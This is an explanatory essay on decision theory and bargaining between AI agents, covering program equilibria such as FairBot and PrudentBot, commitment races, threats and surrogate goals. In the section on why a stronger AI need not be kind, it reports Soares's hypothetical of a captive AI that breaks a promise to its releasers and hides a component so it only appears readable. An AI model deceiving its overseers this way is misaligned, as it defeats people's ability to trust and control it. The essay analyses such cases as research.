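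## What do theories of rational choice say about an opponent that will not cooperate?

The claim that a rational player would strike first in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma depends on a particular theory of rational choice, which philosophers dispute and AI agents need not follow. The dispute matters most when two agents meet only once, because neither can reward or punish the other later. The payoffs are again 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

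### Three ways of choosing

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the action that will cause the best outcome. In a single simultaneous round, its move can't affect its rival's, so it compares its options with the rival's move held fixed. Defecting gives it a better outcome whichever move the rival makes, so it defects.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It cooperates if its cooperation would be strong evidence that the rival is cooperating too.

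An agent that follows logical decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If the rival runs the same procedure, the agent treats their two moves as a single choice. The best-known version of logical decision theory is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an improvement on the causal and evidential theories.

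Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an agent playing against her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two causal agents defect and get $1,000 each, while two evidential agents, or two logical ones, cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

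We can compare the theories with one calculation. Let *x* be the chance that the rival cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *y* the chance that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3*x*, and defecting is worth 1 + 4*y*. A causal agent always treats *x* and *y* as equal, because its move doesn't affect the rival's. An evidential agent lets them differ if its move is evidence about the rival's, and a logical agent lets them differ if the rival's move depends on the same decision procedure as its own.

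DefectBot is a program that always defects. Against it, *x* and *y* are both 0, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1. Under all three theories, an agent that knows it is facing DefectBot should therefore defect. The same is true for any rival, even a friendly one, whose move has no connection to the agent's, because 3*x* is always less than 1 + 4*x*.

The theories disagree only when the moves are linked. Suppose the rival has a chance *m* of making the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. For an evidential agent, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*, so cooperating is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. At 80 percent, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, but at 60 percent defecting is better, at 2.6 to 1.8.

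The agent can't estimate *m* simply by counting how often its past moves matched the rival's. If it has always defected against DefectBot, their moves have matched every time, but they would stop matching as soon as the agent cooperated. The agent needs evidence that the rival would match its cooperation as well as its defection.

Human beings hardly ever meet a near-copy of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software is routinely copied, so an AI agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself, perhaps one run by somebody else. They add that the philosophical literature offers little guidance on how to build a learning agent that cooperates with its copy. Some training methods produce behaviour closer to causal decision theory and others produce behaviour closer to evidential decision theory, so an agent may end up following a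 theory that nobody chose for it.

### Predictions and coincidences

A rival's move can depend on the agent's reasoning even if the rival is not a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has set out two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and usually gets only $1,000. Evidential and logical agents take only the closed box and usually get the million. The predictor may be built quite differently from the agent, but it contains a model of how the agent decides.

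Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than it would by taking only the closed one, whatever the closed one contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can become rich by predictably taking only the closed box.

Evidential and logical agents choose differently when two things are correlated but neither depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while a logical agent smokes, because its decision doesn't affect whether it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that refined versions of the evidential theory also permit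 smoking, but say that these versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose that a developer usually pairs its peaceful agents with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and its aggressive agents with DefectBot, which always defects. An agent that doesn't know which program it faces might treat its own cooperation as evidence that it faces CooperateBot. An unrefined evidential agent could cooperate for that reason, and DefectBot would sometimes exploit it. A logical agent would defect, because neither program's move depends on what the agent does.

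To use the logical theory, an agent must know which events depend on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer is clear for an exact copy and for DefectBot, but much less clear for a rival that was trained on some of the same data and reasons in a roughly similar way.

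### Programs that read each other's code

Two AI agents might establish the link directly by reading each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program sees the other's code before it moves. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has reason to switch. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since neither player could gain by replacing only its own program. A player with no objection to cooperation may therefore submit DefectBot because it expects to meet one.

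CliqueBot is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, it would defect against a version of itself that differed only by a comment in the code. Two agents with the same policy would also defect against each other if different programmers had written them. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever.

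*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates with an opponent that will defect.

It is harder to see what two FairBots would do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other cooperates only if it can prove the same about the first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. In fact both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem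 concerns statements that would be true if they could be proved. If a system of axioms can prove that a statement has this property, it can prove the statement itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "Both FairBots cooperate."
2. If there were a proof of this statement, each FairBot would find it, learn that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate.
3. Anyone can check step 2 by reading the two programs, so the axioms can prove that the statement would be true if it were provable.
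4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove the statement.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless chain of proofs about proofs by using a sentence that refers to itself, which Critch and colleagues give as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents verified the quoted sentence, they could also verify that they would cooperate, and would then do so. This is what the quoted sentence states, so the reasoning proves it, and the agents cooperate.

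The same argument can produce conflict. Critch and colleagues consider a program that sounds more trusting than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two of these programs meet, a proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they defect. FairBot avoids this outcome because only a proof of cooperation changes its move. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt FairBot's kind of policy. Otherwise, agents that cooperate only because they can't read each other may defect once they can.

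### PrudentBot and the treatment of DefectBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which it could exploit for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

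PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms for the second test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it must rule out any proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists if the axioms are consistent, but Gödel showed that they can't prove their own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds their consistency as an axiom.

The table shows each program's move (C for cooperate, D for defect) and its payoff.

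| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, 3 | C, 0 | C, 3 | C, 0 | 6 |
| DefectBot | D, 5 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | C, 3 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | D, 5 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | 12 |

DefectBot earns most of its total from CooperateBot, so without CooperateBot its total would fall from 8 to 3, while FairBot and PrudentBot would each get 7. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, making it harder for DefectBots to survive. In 2022 they still listed as an open problem whether a PrudentBot with limited computing power could exist.

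Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may seem harsh, by comparing the program to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital, but doesn't. Few people would feel they owed it to the virus to infect their friends. Neither the virus nor CooperateBot is responding to anything the other side might decide.

PrudentBot's second test gives an agent another reason not to cooperate with DefectBot. An agent that did so would lose 1 point in that game and fail the test, so it would lose the cooperation of every PrudentBot that read its code. The strength of this reason depends on which other programs read the agent's code. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. No program can do best against both PrudentBot and TrollBot, although they think TrollBot is unlikely to arise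 naturally.

### When a rival only looks like a DefectBot

Several kinds of rival behave like DefectBot but are very different from it. One is an ordinary causal agent, which defects against everyone in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma but, like any player of that game, would accept an enforceable deal.

A rival may also defect because of the agent's own program. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but would cooperate if CooperateBot's designer replaced it with FairBot. A designer who proved only the defection might wrongly conclude that PrudentBot never cooperates. To show that a rival is a DefectBot, an agent has to show that the rival would defect against every program the agent could become.

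A failed proof is even weaker evidence that a rival won't cooperate. Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs each program can consider. A program limited to ten characters can't even prove that DefectBot defects, though one limited to a billion can. A FairBot with too low a limit will defect against its own copy, and from outside it will look just like DefectBot. An agent that fails to prove that its rival will cooperate may be right to defect, but it hasn't proved that the rival will defect.

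More computing power reduces this problem but does not remove it. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot. These programs would cooperate, but proving that they would takes progressively stronger axioms. They say that any program of the general type they study that defects against DefectBot will also fail to cooperate with a WaitFairBot that requires strong enough axioms, though they only sketch the proof. So no program of this type can protect itself from every true DefectBot without also failing to cooperate with some rivals that would have cooperated.

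Searching for proofs can also take too long, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs could finish almost immediately if they tried the relevant proof first. This works best when their designers agree on a standard form, which hostile designers may not do.

The rival's code may also be too complex to analyse. A program like FairBot cooperates only when it can verify that its rival will too. This gives others a reason to write readable code, but it also means the program defects against a sincere rival whose code is unreadable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They favour programs that run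 an opponent's code instead of trying to prove what it will do.

Oesterheld's version cooperates with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it meets itself, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about a hundred on average, and both programs cooperate. Against DefectBot, its expected payoff is 0.99 instead of 1. In exchange for this small loss, it doesn't have to understand its opponent, but it does need a faithful copy of the opponent to run, which a hostile rival has little reason to provide.

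More often, agents will have only partial information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief about which program its opponent has submitted. If that belief never varies with the opponent, each program is effectively choosing a move, and the usual argument for defection applies. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the amount that emerged from a simulated evolutionary process in which successful programs became more common. A rival might therefore be refusing to cooperate because it knows too little about the agent, in which case the agent could help by revealing more about itself.

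An evidential or logical agent can also decide when it is unsure what kind of rival it faces. Suppose it thinks its rival is a DefectBot with probability *d*, and otherwise expects the rival to match its move. Cooperating is worth 3(1 − *d*) and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate if *d* is below 2/3. If the payoff for being exploited were −10 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to 2/13, or about 15 percent. As with the fearful rivals considered earlier, a more vulnerable agent should stop cooperating at a lower probability of being exploited.

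### Faked evidence of good faith

A true DefectBot benefits from passing for a FairBot, because it gets 5 from an agent it fools and 1 from one it doesn't. It could display one program and run another, or hide a part that overrides the rest. Barasz and colleagues admit that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is one of the most artificial features of their model. In the last example, a rival's code is worth trusting only if the chance that it is genuine exceeds 1/3, or 11/13 if the exploited agent gets −10.

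Posing as a DefectBot makes less sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A FairBot that did so would lower its payoff from 3 to 1. A rival gains from appearing unwilling to cooperate only when others give way, as they might to a threat.

Current AI systems have some of the skills these models require. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it. But reading a short program is much easier than reading the network that wrote it, so two AIs may do better to let short programs act for them, provided each can check that the other's program controls what happens.

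### Keeping a promise after gaining power

Logical decision theory could help with the commitment problem that leads to preventive war, if a rival can read an agent well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, first described by Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000, which the passenger would have to withdraw on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay once they are safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind. A logical agent pays, because the driver's decision to give it a lift depended on predicting that it would.

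A rising power is in the passenger's position. In the earlier two-period example, war gave the leader 1.7 and the rival 0.1. Both would have preferred a deal that gave the leader 1.8 and the rival 0.2, but the rival could get 0.4 by breaking it.

Suppose the leader can predict with accuracy *a* whether the rival will keep the deal, and attacks if it expects betrayal. A rival that will keep the deal gets 0.2 if the leader predicts correctly and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 + 0.1*a*. A rival that will break it gets 0.1 if the leader predicts correctly and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.4 − 0.3*a*. A logical agent would therefore keep the deal if *a* is above 75 percent. The leader must also be more than 75 percent sure that the rival will keep the deal, since a broken deal would leave the leader with only 1.4. A causal agent could reach the same result if it had a way to bind itself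 in advance.

### Why a stronger AI need not be kind

Soares has argued separately that an AI that keeps promises and cooperates with its copies would not necessarily treat weaker parties well. A logical agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it. It would spare a weaker party only if that party's choice depended on what the agent was going to do.

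Soares imagines people who hold captive a powerful AI that cares only about making paperclips. They will release it if it promises them half of the reachable universe. They can't really follow its reasoning, but they give it a 50 percent chance of keeping the promise and decide that this is better than the alternatives. They would have released a treacherous AI on the same grounds, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its word and loses half the universe.

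Let *s* be the share the AI promised, *x* the chance that people would release it if it were going to keep the promise, and *y* the chance that they would release it if it were not. Keeping the promise is worth (1 − *s*)*x* to the AI, and breaking it is worth *y*. If the AI promised half the universe, keeping the promise is worth more only if people are more than twice as likely to release an AI that will keep its promise as one that will break it. If people are only guessing, *x* and *y* are equal, and the AI does better by breaking any promise to share.

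If the AI were going to keep its word, it would gain by being readable, but it would gain more by only appearing readable. Soares suggests that it could hide a component that only a very capable reader would notice, then cooperate with such readers and betray everyone else. He thinks that people who understood an AI well enough to rule this out could probably build one that wanted to help them.

One objection is that people could ask for much less. If they want only 1 percent, the AI should keep its word as long as *y* is less than 0.99*x*, and even poor judges of character might meet that condition. Soares answers that judging many AIs slightly better than chance isn't enough. The decision to release *this* AI must have depended on its good faith, and the AI can examine what its captors checked. A single star system is roughly a 10⁻²⁴ share of the reachable universe, so to justify keeping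 it, the AI would need to be almost certain that nobody had tracked its intentions. That takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, which he thinks a superintelligence could obtain. His view is a guess about what a superintelligence could learn, and it is more convincing where people never looked at the relevant part of the AI than where they looked and partly understood it.

Other agents might also care how the stronger AI treats the weak. Suppose that a tenth of the agents it will meet are rocks that always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate with rocks. Its average payoff is 3 if it cooperates with everyone, but 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4, if it exploits the rocks. Soares accepts this reasoning but thinks that few powerful agents would punish the exploitation of rocks, and that together they would be unlikely to offer as much as the AI could take.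 PrudentBot's behavior supports his view, because it exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with other programs that exploit CooperateBot.

The stronger AI might also spare its rival for reasons unrelated to its decision theory. Training might have made it care about others, though Soares considers that a false hope. Its goals might have diminishing returns, which he agrees would make it more likely to give up a small share. Or it might expect to lose too much in a war. In the bargaining model, a weaker side that can damage its attacker has something to offer whether or not it can tell how the attacker reasons, and Soares's argument doesn't address this.

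His argument is less convincing when both parties are AIs, because the weaker one may be much better than a human at reading code, and the two may be similar enough in design to predict each other. But if the gap in ability were large, the stronger AI could see exactly what the weaker one would do, while the weaker one could prove nothing about the stronger. A weaker AI that followed FairBot's policy would then defect, and the stronger would defect in return, even if both preferred mutual cooperation. The stronger AI could prevent this by acting through a program simple enough for its rival to check, but it has a reason to do so only if it would gain from the rival's cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would, because its payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If it could take everything without loss whatever the rival did, it would gain nothing from the rival's cooperation,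 and the two would no longer be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

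## What should an agent do when a rival commits itself to fight?

A rival that would rather not fight can still commit itself to fighting unless it gets what it demands. In the running example, war is worth 0.6 of the prize to the stronger side and 0.2 to the weaker. Suppose the weaker side programs itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.35. It will reject an offer of 0.3 and fight, as an implacable rival would, even though accepting would leave it better off. It made the commitment because it expected the stronger side to concede, since conceding would leave that side with 0.65, more than it would get from war.

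A committed rival, unlike an implacable one, has named terms on which it will coexist. The agent has to decide whether to accept them, knowing that accepting may encourage the rival, and anyone else watching, to demand more.

### Winning by giving up choices

Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why a bargainer might want fewer options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he only says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off, so he would really refuse, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

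A rival's commitment to fight can be weaker than it looks. Schelling describes a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, and points out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, an agent facing a committed rival should find out whether anyone, such as the rival's developer, can cancel the commitment.

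Being stronger or smarter doesn't necessarily help in this kind of bargaining. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A crude program that can't reconsider its demands might therefore extract more from a capable agent than a sophisticated program could.

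The tactic fails when both sides use it without knowing the other has. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may commit to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more dangerous version in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins, unless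 both do so at once.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. If they are evenly matched and war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to each. An AI that commits gets 0.6 if its rival holds back and 0.3 if its rival also commits. An AI that holds back gets 0.5 if its rival also holds back and 0.4 if its rival commits. Committing is better when the chance that the rival has committed is below one half. In equilibrium, each commits half the time, and a quarter of their meetings end in a war that neither wanted.

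An obvious remedy is for each AI to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI might refuse to promise this because it expects its rival to take advantage by demanding more.

Even agents that want only to resist bullying can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing any rival that asks for more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing a prize of 1 and get nothing if they disagree. The first AI's utility equals its share, while the second's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first AI 0.67, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution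 gives it 0.62. If the first AI insists on 0.67 and the second will concede only 0.62, they will fight over about a twentieth of the prize, each believing that the other is the aggressor.

Kokotajlo stresses that an agent moves "first" if it fixes its own commitments before it learns about its rival's, regardless of the order in clock time. This can put a capable agent at a disadvantage, because the better it predicts its rival, the sooner it discovers commitments it has reason to accommodate. Schelling similarly observes that nobody can deter a bargainer by announcing a commitment if he is known to be out of reach of messages.

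Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent agents may not avoid the danger, because the race rewards them for committing before they have thought carefully, when they may not yet be wise. Macé and colleagues add, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because there may be no single rational way to bargain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued the opposite, saying that an agent could avoid a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after committing. A note added within days reports a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

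Transparency could ease or worsen races to commit first. Clifton (2020) observes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that a country watching its rival closely is likely to notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver can see him do it. Two AIs would be safest if each could see the other preparing a commitment but neither could gain by displaying a finished one, and it is hard to make preparations visible without making finished commitments visible too.

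### Refusing threats

An agent can also bind itself to refuse all threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent acts for Bob, a business owner. A competitor, Alice, announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Alice would gain $300 if Bob left, and Bob would lose $300 by leaving or $500 if the advertisements ran.

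Once Alice has made the threat, Bob loses less by giving in. But Alice gains $300 if he gives in and loses $100 if he refuses and she carries out the threat, so she profits on average only if the chance that he gives in is above one quarter. If she knows that his agent never gives in, she has no reason to threaten it. An agent known to give in will attract threats from everyone who could profit from them. An agent that follows logical decision theory can reach a policy of never giving in without binding itself in advance, because it treats its response as something that Alice predicted before she made the threat.

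A policy of refusing to yield protects an agent only from rivals that take the policy into account. A simple program may threaten everyone, and a more sophisticated rival may have committed itself before it learned anything about the agent. Suppose a fraction *u* of the rivals Bob meets will threaten him whatever his policy is, and the rest threaten only those who yield. If he always yields, he loses $300 to each rival. If he always refuses, he loses an average of $500*u*, so refusing is better if *u* is below 60 percent. If the threatened harm were $3,000, refusing would be better only if *u* were below 10 percent. The case for always refusing is therefore much weaker for an agent that a rival could destroy.

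A threat can also be hard to distinguish from a rival's ordinary self-interest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful that one would otherwise have no interest in doing. In the running example, war is worth 0.2 to the weaker side, so it isn't making a threat if it says it will fight when offered only 0.15. It is making a threat if it vows to fight when offered 0.25, because fighting would leave it 0.05 worse off than accepting. But if the damage it would suffer from war were only 0.02 instead of 0.1, war would be worth 0.28 to it, and it would have good reason to reject 0.25. The stronger side usually can't observe this damage. If it guesses too high, it will mistake self-interest for a threat, and its policy of refusing threats will lead it into a war that a fair offer would have prevented.

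A rival could also get around the policy by changing its own incentives. Once Schelling's buyer has made his bet, he prefers losing the house to paying $17,000. An AI could do the same by altering its goals so that it valued fighting for its own sake. By the time the agent inspected it, the rival would prefer fighting to backing down. To recognise the manoeuvre, the agent would have to know how its rival came to have those goals, which is harder to establish than what the goals are now. It would also have to decide whether to punish a successor that had no say in the change.

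### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent that accepts every unfair demand invites larger ones, but refusing them all risks war over small differences. Yudkowsky proposed accepting unfair demands only some of the time. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the split. Suppose $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*'s version of the strategy, the responder accepts with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The proposer's average payoff is then slightly less than $6 × 5/6, or $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share.

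The same rule covers larger demands. The responder accepts a demand of *D* with probability just under 5/*D*:

| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance | Responder's average payoff | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 17% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 29% |
| 8 | 62% | 1.2 | 38% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 44% |

A proposer that demands more than 5 gets just under 5 on average, however much it demands. The responder does worse than by accepting everything, but better than by rejecting every unfair offer, which would leave it with nothing. The proposer may have made an honest mistake about what is fair, and the rule punishes it only enough to remove the gain from demanding more.

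This makes the rule useful when two agents disagree sincerely. In the earlier example, one AI claimed 0.67 of the prize and the second thought the first deserved 0.62. If the second AI accepted the claim with probability just under 0.62/0.67, they would fail to agree only about 7 percent of the time, instead of always.

The rule requires more frequent rejection if the proposer has something to fall back on. When rejection means war, and war is worth *W* to the proposer, the chance of acceptance must be below (*F* − *W*)/(*D* − *W*), where *F* is the proposer's fair share and *D* is its demand. In the running example, war is worth 0.2 to the weaker side. Suppose its fair share is 0.3. If it demands 0.35, the stronger side can accept no more than two thirds of the time, which leaves a one-in-three chance of war over a twentieth of the prize. If it demands 0.4, the chance of war rises to one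 half.

In this example, the stronger side can expect about 0.63 by following the rule if the weaker side demands 0.35, compared with 0.65 if it always concedes. But this small average loss doesn't make the rule safe when the war might destroy one of them. The rule works best for disputes that recur and where rejection does only modest harm, such as the loss of a day's trade. It also requires the proposer to know the responder's policy and to believe that the responder will follow it when the random draw comes up "reject".

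### Commitments that wait for the other side

Unconditional commitments are dangerous in a race because they take effect whatever the other side has done. A conditional commitment takes effect only if the other side makes a matching one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains nothing by committing to cooperate unconditionally, because its rival will exploit it. If it commits to cooperate only with a rival that makes the same commitment, as CliqueBot does, the rival does best by matching it.

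In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained artificial agents to make conditional commitments. Each agent first proposes its next move. After seeing all the proposals, each decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If every agent commits, they must all carry out the plan. If any declines, they all choose freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a range of test games, their agents earned higher rewards than agents trained by several other methods.

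An agent can make this kind of offer even to a rival it strongly suspects of being implacable, because it loses nothing if the rival refuses. In these experiments, however, the environment enforced the plan. Two real agents would need an enforcer or a reliable way to check each other's code, and they would also have to agree on a plan. Mutual cooperation is the obvious choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when two agents are dividing a prize, each may hold out for the plan that gives it more.

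### Making a failed bargain harmless

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on a less destructive way of disagreeing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. Each commission can back its demand with an army, and if both do, there is a devastating war.

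The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions not to use armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

| Aliceland, Bobbesia | Result with armies | Result without armies | Value the commissions must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Demand, yield | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
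| Yield, yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain in the same way. Whenever they would have sent their countries to war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3, and every other result is unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change guaranteed to leave every side at least as well off as before, however their representatives would have played.

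For example, in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country's average payoff is 0.75 with armies and 1 under the new instructions. The parliaments need to see each other's instructions and make them conditional on each other, because otherwise one country could secretly keep its army and invade. They don't need to know these probabilities or agree about who deserves the oil.

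Clifton describes a similar arrangement, in which two sides let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets the prize. This is Powell's lottery with the simulation setting the odds, and the loser again has reason to break the agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

None of these arrangements guarantees coexistence. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. In the improved outcome it describes, the two still go to war, but each attempts a takeover without doomsday devices, which is better for both than destruction.

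*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that make their usual demands but renegotiate if those demands would lead to conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper shows that under certain assumptions, rational agents will prefer an arrangement in which each does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. If the first AI demanded 50 percent and the second 80 percent, the first would get at least 20 percent and the second at least 50, so both would keep some power over the future. But if the second AI demanded everything, the first would be guaranteed nothing.

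Agents might also bargain harder if they know that failure is safe. If Aliceland's parliament knows that a clash will do no harm, it may appoint a more aggressive commission, and Bobbesia would then regret taking part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. It regards the conditions under which agents would take part as an important open question.

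### Surrogate goals

An agent can apply the same idea to threats by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives a rival something harmless to threaten. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing her from spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is just as likely to drive Bob out of the market. But if his agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

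Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. But if the two goals carry exactly equal weight, Alice has no positive reason to choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to threats against the original goal, though this could backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

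Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. This is difficult because an agent that understands the scheme knows that its owner has nothing to lose. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways to get language models to behave as if they cared, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Explaining the idea to a model worked much less well than training it on examples or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so it can't take the threat less seriously for being harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

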